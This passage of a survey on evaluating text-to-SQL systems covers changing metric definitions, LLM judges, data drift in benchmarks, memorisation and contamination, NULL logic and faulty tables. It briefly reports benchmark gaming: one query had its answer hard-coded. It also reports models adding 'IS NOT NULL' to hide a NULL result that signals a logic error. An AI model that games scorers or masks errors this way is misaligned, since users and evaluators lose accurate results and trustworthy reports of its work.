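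The guided test caught 101 cases whether the changed fields got extra points or every field had equal weight. It also caught 101 when the researchers removed the old definition from the process, so a tester in this experiment needed only the current definition.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 32 new pairs of definitions, after preregistering their plan. Of 192 cases, 144 were nonconforming. Testing on the current data caught 81 of these, and the other 63 returned the right value there. Generic test data caught 127 and guided test data 137, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.6), though one pair of definitions accounted for four of the ten extra detections. Guidance helped more when each query was tested on two databases instead of eight. With two, the guided test caught 118 cases and the generic test 99.

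#### Would better models do better?

The failure rates come from two small models and one schema that the researchers designed themselves. The rates also depend partly on chance. When each model wrote every query three more times with some randomness, 65 of the 144 cases had mixed outcomes. The prompt supplied the formula for converting currencies because nearly every query in an early trial had got that step wrong.

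Pillai (2026) reports a much better result in *GROUND*, where a model with exact definitions in its prompt made no errors in the metric formulas on synthetic questions about car dealerships. But the check looks for the approved formula in the text of the query, so a query can pass and still mishandle a month without refunds.

Larger models also have trouble applying written rules to complicated questions. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on questions from real company logs. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 6.8% without the business rules, 15.9% with long documents containing them and 21.4% with short notes giving only the relevant rules. On a sample of 212 questions with the short notes, human experts scored 84.0% and Claude Code 20.3%, so most of the questions could be answered from the notes.

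### Asking a language model to judge

Zhu and colleagues also tested a simpler check, giving a language model the definition and the query and asking whether they match. They used the same two models that had written the queries. Both models rejected almost every case, correctly for 103 and 104 of the 104 nonconforming ones but wrongly for 29 and 32 of the 33 conforming ones.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts to ask for a concrete counterexample before any rejection. With the version that had worked best in trials, gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected one of the 33 conforming cases but caught only 68 of the 104 nonconforming ones. Gemma-4-12b caught 100 but still wrongly rejected 25 conforming cases. The test-database method wrongly rejected none, which is guaranteed because it rejects a query only after finding a legal database on which the query is wrong.

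Other judges have done much better on a different task. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed closely with human reviewers on a random sample of 200 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.94 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also examined a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which had rejected 77.1% of the sound queries in a sample made up mostly of queries it had flagged. It often treated only grades A to D as valid and rejected queries whose results included other codes, such as `E` and `z`. The 200 questions concerned a single table and didn't involve changing definitions, so it is unclear how well the stronger judges would do on the cases from Zhu and colleagues.

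### Stored answers in a live benchmark

A saved query at least reads the current rows each time it runs, while a saved answer goes out of date as soon as the relevant rows change. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) tested agents that reused what they had learned in earlier sessions with simulated apps. After the researchers changed the underlying data without telling the agents, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 18.4%. Agents that solved each task from scratch scored 68.9% on the changed data.

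Spider 2.0-Snow scores a query by comparing its result with stored result files, but some of the benchmark's databases are live and continue to change. A query can therefore return the right answer for today's data and still be marked wrong.

Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examines 32 questions on which a generated query did not match the stored result. The company, which developed the corrected benchmark Spider2-E, attributes 20 of the mismatches to changes in the data, five to differences between database programs, three to databases that their owners had withdrawn, and only four to mistakes in the query.

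The changes in the data can be small. The documentation for Emergence AI's *Spider2-E* lists a user count that rose from 465 to 467 and a medical case count that rose from 3,373 to 3,377. One reference query calculates people's ages from today's date, so its results change every January even if the rows stay the same. Emergence AI replaced the date with the fixed year 2025, the year the benchmark's creators stored the results.

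The company first tried adding current results to the list of accepted answers, but the data soon changed again. It then removed the 20 questions and the three whose databases had been withdrawn, leaving 524 of the original 547.

Some of the 20 cases may not be data drift. In one, the query returned the same rows in a different order. In another, the data had never been available on Snowflake. In a third, a balance changed sign, but according to the documentation, the query may have subtracted in the opposite order.

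If no system could match the stored results for the 23 removed questions, the highest possible score on the original benchmark would be 95.8%. Emergence AI suggests that a very high score may mean the system was tested before the data had changed much, or that it exploits the benchmark. Emergence AI found that one of the 32 queries had the answer written into it, and its revised scorer rejects some queries of this kind.

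Emergence AI recommends testing on a fixed copy of the data. Another option is to rerun the reference query whenever a system is tested, so that its result and the system's come from the same rows. On Spider 2.0-Snow, this would work for only the 120 or so questions with a public reference query. It also doesn't help when a definition changes, because the saved reference query still uses the old definition. After the shop's owner redefines revenue, the reference query still returns 40 for January, so a new query that correctly returns 30 fails the test.

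## Whether the model follows the database or its memory

Outdated information can also come from the model, which learns many facts and a lot of public SQL during training. Suppose an analyst edits a football database for a what-if exercise so that it lists Lyon as the capital of France, then asks for the capital.

If a table lists Lyon as the capital of France, a language model that is given the table's rows in its prompt and answers directly may answer "Lyon" from the table or "Paris" from memory. In text-to-SQL, the model instead writes a query to run on the database. The query `SELECT capital FROM countries WHERE name = 'France'` returns Lyon, whatever the model learned in training.

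But memory can enter the query itself. For the question "How many clubs play in the capital of France?", a model could write either of these:

```sql
-- Takes the capital from memory
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM clubs WHERE city = 'Paris';

-- Takes the capital from the database
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM clubs
JOIN countries ON clubs.city = countries.capital
WHERE countries.name = 'France';
```

For a question about the capital of France, a model can write a query that looks up the capital in the database or one that uses "Paris" from memory. Both queries return the same number while the database lists Paris as the capital, but their results can differ on a counterfactual database that lists another city. A model can also rely on memory for the spelling of a stored value, a medical code, the name of a table, or, if the question comes from a public benchmark, an entire query.

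### Answering directly from changed tables

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, gave ten models tables that contradict well-known facts. Their benchmark, ContraTable, pairs a factual football database with a counterfactual copy, in which a program swapped values that models are likely to have memorized, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship.

The swaps are one-to-one, so if France gets Madrid as its capital, no other country does. No country keeps its own capital. Values that belong together, such as a country's name and its code, change together. Dates of birth and heights shift slightly, while row identifiers, transfers and match events do not change.

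The researchers filled in 214 question templates once for each database, which gave 214 matched pairs. Of these, 61 need one row from one table, 79 need a join, and 74 need several steps, such as finding a player's latest transfer before a given date. A program computed the correct answers. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to use only the tables shown, without revealing which version the tables came from. The prompt always included the necessary rows, along with some irrelevant ones.

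The table gives the accuracy of six of the models in percent, first with the real facts and then with the swapped ones.

| Model | One table | Join | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
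| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

For GPT-5.4-Mini, the gap between the two databases was 0, 10.13 and 18.92 points across the three levels, the last equal to 14 of the 74 questions. It was the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at each level. Six of the others had their largest gap on joins, perhaps because they already got many of the multi-step questions wrong with the real facts, so their scores on those could not fall as far.

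Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many referred to real-world knowledge. They did not test what the models answer without the tables, or count how many wrong answers matched the real fact, but they plan to do both. Some of the gap could therefore still come from ordinary reading mistakes.

All the models were small, and the open ones had at most about 9 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. GPT-4o graded each answer together with its explanation, so a right answer with a faulty explanation could count as wrong. The researchers checked some of these grades by hand and revised the grading prompt, but they don't report how often they agreed with GPT-4o.

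These results concern direct answering only. Wang and Liu have yet to run the same questions through a text-to-SQL system.

### Identifiers written from memory

Much of the evidence on memory in generated queries comes from SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Skype", "developer" and the name of a company. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, gives every thing a number that starts with Q and every relation a number that starts with P. A query for the developer of Skype looks like this:

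```sparql
SELECT ?company WHERE { wd:Q40984 wdt:P178 ?company }
```

Q40984 is Skype and P178 is "developer". Nothing in the numbers reveals their meaning, so a model must either receive them or remember them.

*SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts on 11 open-weight models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Given only the question, the best model, Mistral-Large, answered 6% of the questions from QALD-9-plus, a popular benchmark. It answered 61% when the prompt also listed the right identifiers and their meanings. The third prompt replaced the identifiers with random numbers, such as `kg:6211` for Skype, and did not mention Wikidata. Mistral-Large's score fell to 46%, although the prompt still contained everything the model needed. Qwen 2.5 72B's score fell less, from 56% to 50%.

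Memory may not explain all of this drop, because the random numbers also remove the letters that distinguish things from relations in Wikidata's identifiers.

Stronger evidence is that the models wrote real Wikidata identifiers that were not in the masked prompt. In a query about Jupiter's moons, one model used `wdt:P2067`, Wikidata's identifier for mass. Gashkov and colleagues report such errors at a rate of 8% to 32% on QALD-9-plus, depending on the model, but do not state what these are percentages of. Their figures for invalid queries cover all three prompts. If the percentages for these errors do too, the rate for the masked prompt alone is about three times as high.

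On MCWQ, a rarely used benchmark that also draws on Wikidata, the figures were only 0% to 16%. Accuracy was also much lower, with no model getting more than 15% right with the real identifiers, or more than two of 155 questions with the masked ones. The researchers attribute this to the models not having memorised MCWQ. When they rewrote 140 awkwardly worded questions in better English, the scores barely changed. But MCWQ may just be harder, since many of its questions combine several conditions and better English doesn't make the queries any simpler.

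Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, measured more directly what models remember. In a set of 200 common Wikidata entities, GPT-4 matched names and identifiers correctly for 74% of the 39 most popular and 48% of the rest. They then had models write queries for the Wikidata version of QALD-9 and scored the overlap between the returned and correct answers out of 100. GPT-4 scored 62.7 when it had the identifiers with their names, 58.0 with the identifiers alone and 25.1 with neither. It could apparently recognise many identifiers without their names, but recalling the right ones unaided was much harder. Llama 3 70B scored 57.9, 48.1 and 4.2 in the same three conditions.

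Newer models still invent identifiers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examines how models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical terms. When the models could not look codes up, 18% to 54% of those they wrote were invalid. The last digit of each code is a checksum calculated from the others, and in most settings it was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes. A simple program could therefore catch nearly all of them, but it would miss a valid code for the wrong disease.

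### Looking up identifiers after writing the query

One remedy is to let the model write the structure of the query and have a separate program fill in the identifiers. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, call their version PGMR. The model writes a placeholder for each identifier, with a name and a short description, such as "Albert Einstein, German-born theoretical physicist". The program looks up each name in a stored list. If it finds no match or several, it picks the entry whose name and description are closest to those in the placeholder.

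The more common approach, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches for the identifiers that best fit the question and puts them into the prompt before the model writes, but the model can ignore them. The table compares the methods for Llama 3.1 8B on two benchmarks. The answer score, out of 100, again measures overlap with the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Method | Queries with a nonexistent identifier (%) | Queries with exactly the right entities (%) | Answer score |
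|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | from memory | 89.84 | 1.52 | 19.89 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | RAG | 7.23 | 90.19 | 81.66 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | PGMR | 0.0 | 94.26 | 88.73 |
| QALD-10 | from memory | 89.09 | 1.27 | 3.93 |
| QALD-10 | RAG | 8.12 | 60.15 | 35.46 |
| QALD-10 | PGMR | 0.0 | 53.55 | 39.41 |

The zeros follow from the design, since every identifier comes from the stored list and the researchers count one as nonexistent only if it is missing from that list. PGMR can still choose an identifier that exists but refers to the wrong thing. On QALD-10, which has more complex questions, it found exactly the right entities less often than RAG did. The same happened with GPT-4o, where PGMR scored 65.48% and RAG scored 74.62%. PGMR's answers were still better overall for both models.

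The stored list contained only identifiers from the benchmark, which made the search easier than it would be over all of Wikidata. When Sharma and colleagues added irrelevant entities to make the list of entities nine times as long, the share of queries equivalent to the reference fell by about 4%. Each lookup took 0.0016 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for the model to write a query.

PGMR can also abstain. The researchers removed some entities from the list and had the program refuse whenever its best match fell below a similarity threshold. Raising the threshold led to more correct refusals but fewer correct answers to questions the system could still handle. They found the best balance at about 0.85.

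SQL systems can apply the same idea to the values in a filter. In one hospital database, a common form of heart disease appears as `Crnry athrscl natve vssl`, which a model is unlikely to write unless it has seen the data. *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records* (2026) describes a program that checks each text value in a finished query's filters against the values stored in the relevant column and changes it to the stored spelling. The program doesn't change numbers, table names or column names, and it logs every replacement. The log matters because the closest stored value may not be what the user meant.

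### Benchmarks the model may have memorised

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The Spider benchmark has been public since 2018, so a model may answer one of its questions by reproducing a memorised query. A high score would then overstate how well the model handles a company's private database.

#### Termite, an unpublished counterpart to Spider

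*Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) introduces Termite, a benchmark to compare with Spider. Termite has ten hand-made databases and 202 questions, and the researchers encrypted the files to keep them out of search engines and training data. They matched Spider's average number of tables and columns and used the same rules to grade difficulty.

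They first checked whether GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, knew the schemas by hiding a quarter of the column names in each table and asking it to restore them. It restored an average of 33% of the hidden names for Spider and 13% for Termite, and all of them in two Spider databases.

GPT-3.5 then wrote queries for both benchmarks, and the researchers scored those queries with distilled test suites. In a harder version, they removed the foreign keys and sample rows from the prompt. They expected accuracy to drop less if the model remembered the schema.

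| Difficulty | Spider (%) | Termite (%) | Spider, harder version (%) | Termite, harder version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.11 | 74.00 | 91.08 | 62.00 |
| Medium | 77.21 | 67.06 | 72.71 | 63.70 |
| Hard | 48.83 | 28.33 | 48.71 | 22.67 |
| Extra hard | 30.94 | 31.14 | 28.96 | 28.98 |

Termite may simply be harder than Spider. To test this, the researchers asked ten people who knew SQL to choose the right query from three options for 20 questions from each benchmark. The participants averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite, which suggests that Termite is not harder for people. But recognising a correct query is easier than writing one, and two benchmarks that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for a model.

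The harder version gives mixed support for memorisation. On medium questions, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite. The largest drop was on Termite's easy questions, which use only one table and so don't need foreign keys. The missing sample rows may explain that drop, or it may be chance, since Termite has only about 50 easy questions. The test of hidden column names is better evidence that GPT-3.5 had seen Spider, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap in accuracy came from memory.

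#### SPENCE, a test with increasingly distant rewordings

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) reword each benchmark question and compare a model's accuracy on the two versions, instead of comparing new questions with old ones. They hypothesise that a model that has memorised a question will cope with a close rewording but do worse as the sentence structure moves further from the original.

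GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings of each question, using a prompt that included the schema and reference query. A program then ranked the rewordings by how many changes would turn the original's grammatical structure into theirs, and discarded those whose meaning seemed too different. Six models wrote queries for the rest.

For each model, the researchers calculated Kendall's rank correlation between a rewording's distance and the change in accuracy. A value of −1 means accuracy falls at every step, and 0 means there is no trend.

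| Benchmark | Released | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

The correlation measures how steadily accuracy falls, not how far. On Spider, every model's accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the most distant rewordings, while on BIRD the accuracy changes stayed close to zero. One Spider question asks for "all distinct countries" of singers over 20, and the model correctly used `DISTINCT`. When the wording changed to "the unique countries", the model left `DISTINCT` out.

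Safarzadeh and colleagues tested several other explanations. The distant rewordings were not much longer than the close ones. In the one model they checked, the decline remained among rewordings that shared a similar number of words with the original. It also appeared when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the rewordings for Spider, although the three models tested lost only 6 to 8 points. Human reviewers judged more than 85% of 300 Spider rewordings equivalent to the original, with no clear difference between close and distant ones. Changes in meaning may therefore explain some of the lost accuracy, but probably not why more distant rewordings lowered it further.

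BIRD has the most complex questions of the four benchmarks, so it should have shown the largest decline if difficulty alone were the cause. But the benchmarks also differ in style, and the researchers acknowledge that a correlation with age doesn't prove contamination.

The rewordings may also have made BIRD's questions easier. One original question asks about schools under the "Elementary School District", which the system has to translate into code 52. All nine rewordings that the paper prints for this question contain the number 52, presumably because GPT-5 saw it in the reference query. If this happened often, it hid part of any decline.

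#### Other signs of memorisation

Yang and colleagues found that three leading models reproduced a faulty join common in Spider's training data. This is good evidence that the models had learned from that data, because a copied mistake is harder to explain by the difficulty of the task.

*LuthorSQL* (2026) tested whether AI agents had memorised the text of benchmark questions. The agents saw only the first half of each question and had to complete it without access to any database. Across four sets of questions, telling them the benchmark's name raised the overlap with the real text by 0.11 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this gain could come from knowing the benchmark's usual style, and an agent that remembers a question may not remember its query.

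Memory can affect an agent's behaviour as well as its score. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) reports that many models had memorised the schemas of two public hospital databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and wrote SQL without inspecting the tables. The researchers therefore renamed the tables (`patients` became `demographics`, for example) so that a query written from memory would fail.

Renaming tables and columns also helps with the objection that new questions may be harder, because the rows and the required logic stay the same. However, after Khoeurn and colleagues gave the tables and columns in 30 databases meaningless names such as `t_8e107`, they found that 213 of the 2,312 descriptions in the databases' semantic layers still mentioned the old names. Meaningless names also remove clues that a system could legitimately use, so a lower score would not necessarily mean that the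 system had relied on memory. *LuthorSQL* instead used a model to choose new names that shared no word of three or more letters with the old ones. It rewrote the reference queries to match, and all 177 still returned their original results.

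## Missing, duplicated and inconsistent data

The tests described so far mostly assume that the stored rows are accurate. Real databases contain blanks, repeated records and typing mistakes, and these can make a query that works on clean data return a wrong number without an error message. The table shows six small faults in the shop's database. Each line makes one change to the original rows.

| Fault | Change to the data | Question | Result of a reasonable query | True answer |
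|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Order 5 loses its status | How many orders were not cancelled? | 4 | 5 |
| Duplicate row | A clerk enters order 4 again as order 7 | How much has Ben paid? | 110 | 80 |
| Broken link | Order 6 has customer number 33 instead of 3 | How much has each customer paid? | Caro is missing | 70 for Caro |
| Mixed formats | Order 6 has the status `Paid` | What do all paid orders add up to? | 145 | 215 |
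| Mixed units | Order 2 has its amount in cents, 2500 | How much has Ana paid? | 2,540 | 65 |
| Outlier | Order 6 has the amount 7000 instead of 70 | What is the average paid order? | 1,429 | 43 |

The owner would probably notice an average of 1,429, but 110 for Ben looks plausible. The schema's rules catch only some of these faults. A foreign key blocks customer 33 if the database enforces it, but the primary key allows the duplicate because it has a new order number, and `DISTINCT` keeps it for the same reason. Merging all orders with the same customer, date and amount would remove the duplicate, but would also delete a real second purchase on the same day.

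### NULL and three-valued logic

Missing values cause the least obvious errors, because SQL has special rules for them. It treats NULL as a value it doesn't know, so comparing anything with NULL gives a third result, "unknown", instead of true or false. Suppose order 5 has lost its status and the owner runs this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status != 'cancelled';
```

The condition is true for orders 1, 2, 4 and 6, false for order 3 and unknown for order 5. `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true, so the count is 4. The opposite condition, `status = 'cancelled'`, gives 1. The two counts add up to 5, although the table has 6 orders.

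In ordinary logic, every row meets either a condition or its opposite. *Time to Move on* (2026) writes this as

$$\sigma_{\theta}(E) \cup \sigma_{\neg\theta}(E) = E$$

where $\sigma_{\theta}(E)$ means the rows of table $E$ that meet condition $\theta$. The equation fails in SQL whenever the condition is unknown for some row. The paper argues for dropping the third value altogether, since ordinary logic gives the same result on all but one of the queries in TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard database benchmarks.

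The queries that it does affect can go badly wrong. Suppose the shop starts selling to guests and leaves the customer number of those orders empty. Dan has signed up but not ordered, and the owner wants a list of customers like him:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE customer_id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);
```

The query lists Dan only if his number, 4, differs from every number in the orders table. It differs from 1, 2 and 3, but comparing it with NULL gives unknown, so the whole condition is unknown and Dan is left out. A single guest order therefore leaves the list empty, as a similar example in *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) shows. A query that uses `NOT EXISTS` to check for orders with Dan's number finds none and correctly lists him.

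Human annotators write such queries too. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, found 348 reference queries in Spider that use `NOT IN` on a column that could contain NULLs. Some return the right rows now but would return none if a single NULL were added to that column.

Missing values can also cause errors in sorting and averaging. SQLite puts NULLs first in ascending order, so a query that sorts to find the smallest order can return one with no amount. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) reports that replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o removed 42.7% of all errors, but some types of error, including this sorting mistake, didn't become rarer. `AVG` skips missing amounts, which gives the same result as assuming that each one equals the average of the known amounts.

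A model that can see its results may hide errors in its query. According to *MCI-SQL*, when a query returns NULL, models tend to add `IS NOT NULL` to get a proper value, even though the NULL is often a sign that the query's logic is wrong. The added condition usually goes against what the user meant.

### What counts as a correct answer

Four orders have a recorded status other than `cancelled`, so 4 is the correct count for the stored rows, but it is too low if Ben did pay for order 5. Semantic equivalence doesn't determine whether the query should count the stored statuses or what actually happened, because the schema allows a blank status. Adding `OR status IS NULL` to the condition raises the count to 5, which would be wrong if Ben had cancelled.

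The owner could leave the order out, repair it or report it separately. If a bank statement shows Ben's payment, repairing the row is best. Without such evidence, an accountant might want "four, plus one with no status", while someone estimating how many boxes to buy would accept five. The choice is often the user's, so a system that can't tell what the user wants may do best to ask.

Blanks can also carry meaning. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) describes a table of taxi fares in which the rest-day price for 17:00 to 20:00 is blank because the weekday price of 7 yuan applies. Language models that read the table inferred this, but the systems that wrote SQL did not. But filling blanks from a neighbouring cell would be a bad rule for the shop's order amounts.

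### RADAR: faults with a known remedy

A benchmark needs one right answer per question, so it has to use faults that have one clearly best treatment. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, asked 12 data science experts to choose public tables, clean them and write questions about them. This produced 53 questions over 27 tables. Other experts then wrote programs that add five kinds of fault:

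- missing data, where a cell is empty
- bad values, such as `-1`, `9999` or `TEST`
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formatting, such as `22 lbs` in one row and `weight = 22` in another
- inconsistent logic, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts

From a clean table, each program makes a faulty copy $T_p$ and a recovered copy $T_r$. The recovered copy shows the table after proper treatment. If a person's body mass index is missing, for example, the program can restore it from height and weight. If a fare is negative and nothing else in the table reveals the true amount, the program drops the row. Writing $f(q, T)$ for the answer that a program computes to question $q$ from table $T$, the correct answer is

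$$A = f(q, T_r)$$

The model is given only $T_p$ and must produce $A$. The faults affect at most 10% of the rows, but always enough to make $f(q, T_p)$ wrong or impossible to compute. A model that calculates correctly but ignores the faults will therefore fail.

The programs work on tables of any length, so Gu and colleagues could generate 2,980 table–question pairs in four sizes and three widths. They tested all their models on 313 of these pairs, whose tables each had ten columns and about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). The models either answered directly or wrote Python code and ran it on the table in up to five steps. In both cases the prompt included an instruction to watch for all five kinds of fault. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the nine models.

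| Model | Method | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | direct | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | direct | 71.7 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | code | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini | direct | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
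| o4-mini | code | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so a gap of a few points means little, but the larger differences are clear. Writing code fixed the arithmetic, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 17.0% to 98.1% on clean tables, but most of the problems with faulty data remained. With code, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered every question on clean tables but fewer than half of those on tables with contradictory cells. Contradictions are harder to find than blanks because the model has to compare several columns.

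Data problems that are easy to spot can still be hard to fix. Gu and colleagues found that models using code often applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a blank, without working out what was wrong. That works when the row should be deleted. Using code, o4-mini answered 67.6% of those questions correctly, but only 44.8% of the questions where it should have worked out the value from other cells.

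### Newer models on faulty tables

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on the same 313 questions. With code, their accuracy ranged from 32.6% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 59.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The scores given above for o4-mini average about 68%, so these results show no sign of progress. But most of the five are small or mid-priced models, and DeepSeek's ran with its reasoning mode switched off, so the leading models of late 2026 could do much better.

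The same study also separates finding a fault from dealing with it. Reviewers went through 154 of the faulty tables, marked each cell that could affect the answer, and decided whether to correct it or drop its row. Three models then answered the questions from the original table, from a copy with those cells marked as errors, and from a repaired copy. These are the results with code, in percent:

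| Model | Original | Faults marked | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

All three could do the calculation once the faults in the table were fixed. Accuracy rose by only 8 to 11 points when they were told exactly where the faults were, and the 95% intervals for those gains all include or touch zero. Most of the difficulty apparently lies in deciding what to do about a fault. Marking the faults may also have lowered accuracy somewhat, because it wrapped each faulty value in extra text that the code had to remove.

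Models can also report faults that don't matter. In 13 of the 154 tables, the reviewers found no error that affected the question. Qwen Plus inspected each table five times with the rows in a different order, and reported at least one faulty row in 10 of those 13.

The best evidence on stronger models comes from a Microsoft study, *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers damaged tables in 506 ways that a person could undo, such as by swapping decimal points and commas, giving weights in cubic centimetres, or shifting a column down. When the models had the table in the prompt and could run code, GPT-5.4 scored 84.0% on the intact tables and 65.0% on the damaged ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.6% and 78.9%.

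A warning in the prompt that the table might be damaged raised these scores to 74.1% and 84.5%. It helped more with damaged values, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 69.7% to 82.2%, than with damaged layouts. Without the warning, the models tended to treat the table as sound, or threw out odd entries they could have repaired. A warning is easy to add, so it seems worth including in text-to-SQL prompts too, although this study didn't test that.

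### Systems that write SQL

In all of these experiments, the model could inspect the table, and it either wrote Python or answered directly. A text-to-SQL system often receives only the schema and a few sample values. If one order in 10,000 has the status `Paid`, the system may miss it unless it first lists the distinct statuses. Few studies directly test generated SQL on deliberately damaged data, so this problem is hard to quantify.

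Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani had GPT-4o write SQL from the schema and some sample values. Its accuracy was 74.74% on "clean" schemas and 20.12% on "noisy" ones, but this gap does not isolate the effect of dirty data, because the two sets use different tables and questions. The clean set has 95 simple lookups from BIRD. The noisy set has 169 lookups from another benchmark, TableEval, in real web tables with missing headers, incomplete descriptions and inconsistent formatting.

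Both figures are also averages over two versions of each table, the original and one in which the researchers merged several columns into sentences. On the original tables alone, accuracy fell from 87.37% to 24.26%.

When GPT-4o answered directly from the same original tables, its score fell only from 89.47% to 71.60%, a drop of 18 points compared with 63 when writing SQL. If the noisy set were simply harder, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts, so web tables seem to suit SQL badly. The study can't separate the effect of faulty values from that of poor headers or facts buried in text.

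The merged columns are a better-controlled test because each question has the same content in both versions. Across all the question sets, moving the facts into sentences lowered GPT-4o's score from 69.14% to 38.65% when it wrote SQL, but only from 45.37% to 41.93% when it answered directly. The values were all still correct, so this measures only the effect of an awkward format.

RADAR's method would carry over to SQL with one change to the usual scoring. With $D_p$ for a damaged copy of the database and $D_r$ for the recovered copy, a generated query $\hat{Q}$ would pass if

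$$f(\hat{Q}, D_p) = f(Q, D_r)$$

where $f$ again gives the result of running a query. Execution accuracy runs both queries on the damaged rows, so a system that ignores the fault gets full marks if the reference query ignores it too.

### Faults already in the benchmarks

Sabadosh and Kotsovsky checked all 206 databases in Spider and found 41,927 violations of referential integrity, meaning foreign-key values with no matching row in the referenced table. SQLite allows these violations because it doesn't enforce foreign keys by default.

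The violations are concentrated in three databases, which account for 41,913 of them. Seven others have fewer than ten each, and the remaining 196 have none.

| Database | Part of Spider | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| sakila_1 | training | 38,273 |
| flight_2 | development | 2,400 |
| flight_4 | training | 1,240 |
| Seven others | all parts | 14 |

The number of violations in a database is a poor guide to how much they distort scores. In flight_2, all 1,200 flights have a stray space before both airport codes, so no flight matches any airport. Spider's development set has 80 questions about this database, and this one formatting mistake makes the reference query return an empty or wrong result for 50 of them, or almost 5% of the whole development set. A system can then be marked wrong for removing the spaces and finding the right flights, or marked correct for overlooking them and returning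 the same empty result as the reference query.

Most of Spider's questions involve no broken links, so a system's average score on the benchmark barely measures how well it handles them.

*LLMSQL* (Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues, 2025) found that 49.25% of WikiSQL's reference queries returned no data. For 41.22% of all queries, it attributed this to differences in upper and lower case. One question asks how many people attended when the opponent was "twins", but the table spells the name `Twins`. The reference query counts rows, so it returns 0, which looks like a real answer. The query should also have added up the attendance figures instead of counting rows.

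BIRD's annotators overlooked faults in the data too. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes 259 corrections to the reference queries in BIRD's development set. Some corrections changed a filter to match the stored values or added explicit NULL handling.

How the maintainers repair such a benchmark affects what it tests afterwards. Pihulski and colleagues often changed the spelling in both the query and the question to match the table, so a system no longer has to discover how a name is spelled in the data. Deleting the stray spaces from flight_2 would make its reference queries work, but would also remove the fault. Rewriting those queries to ignore the spaces would leave the fault in place, and systems that handle untidy data well would get credit for doing so.

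## Reworded questions and redesigned tables

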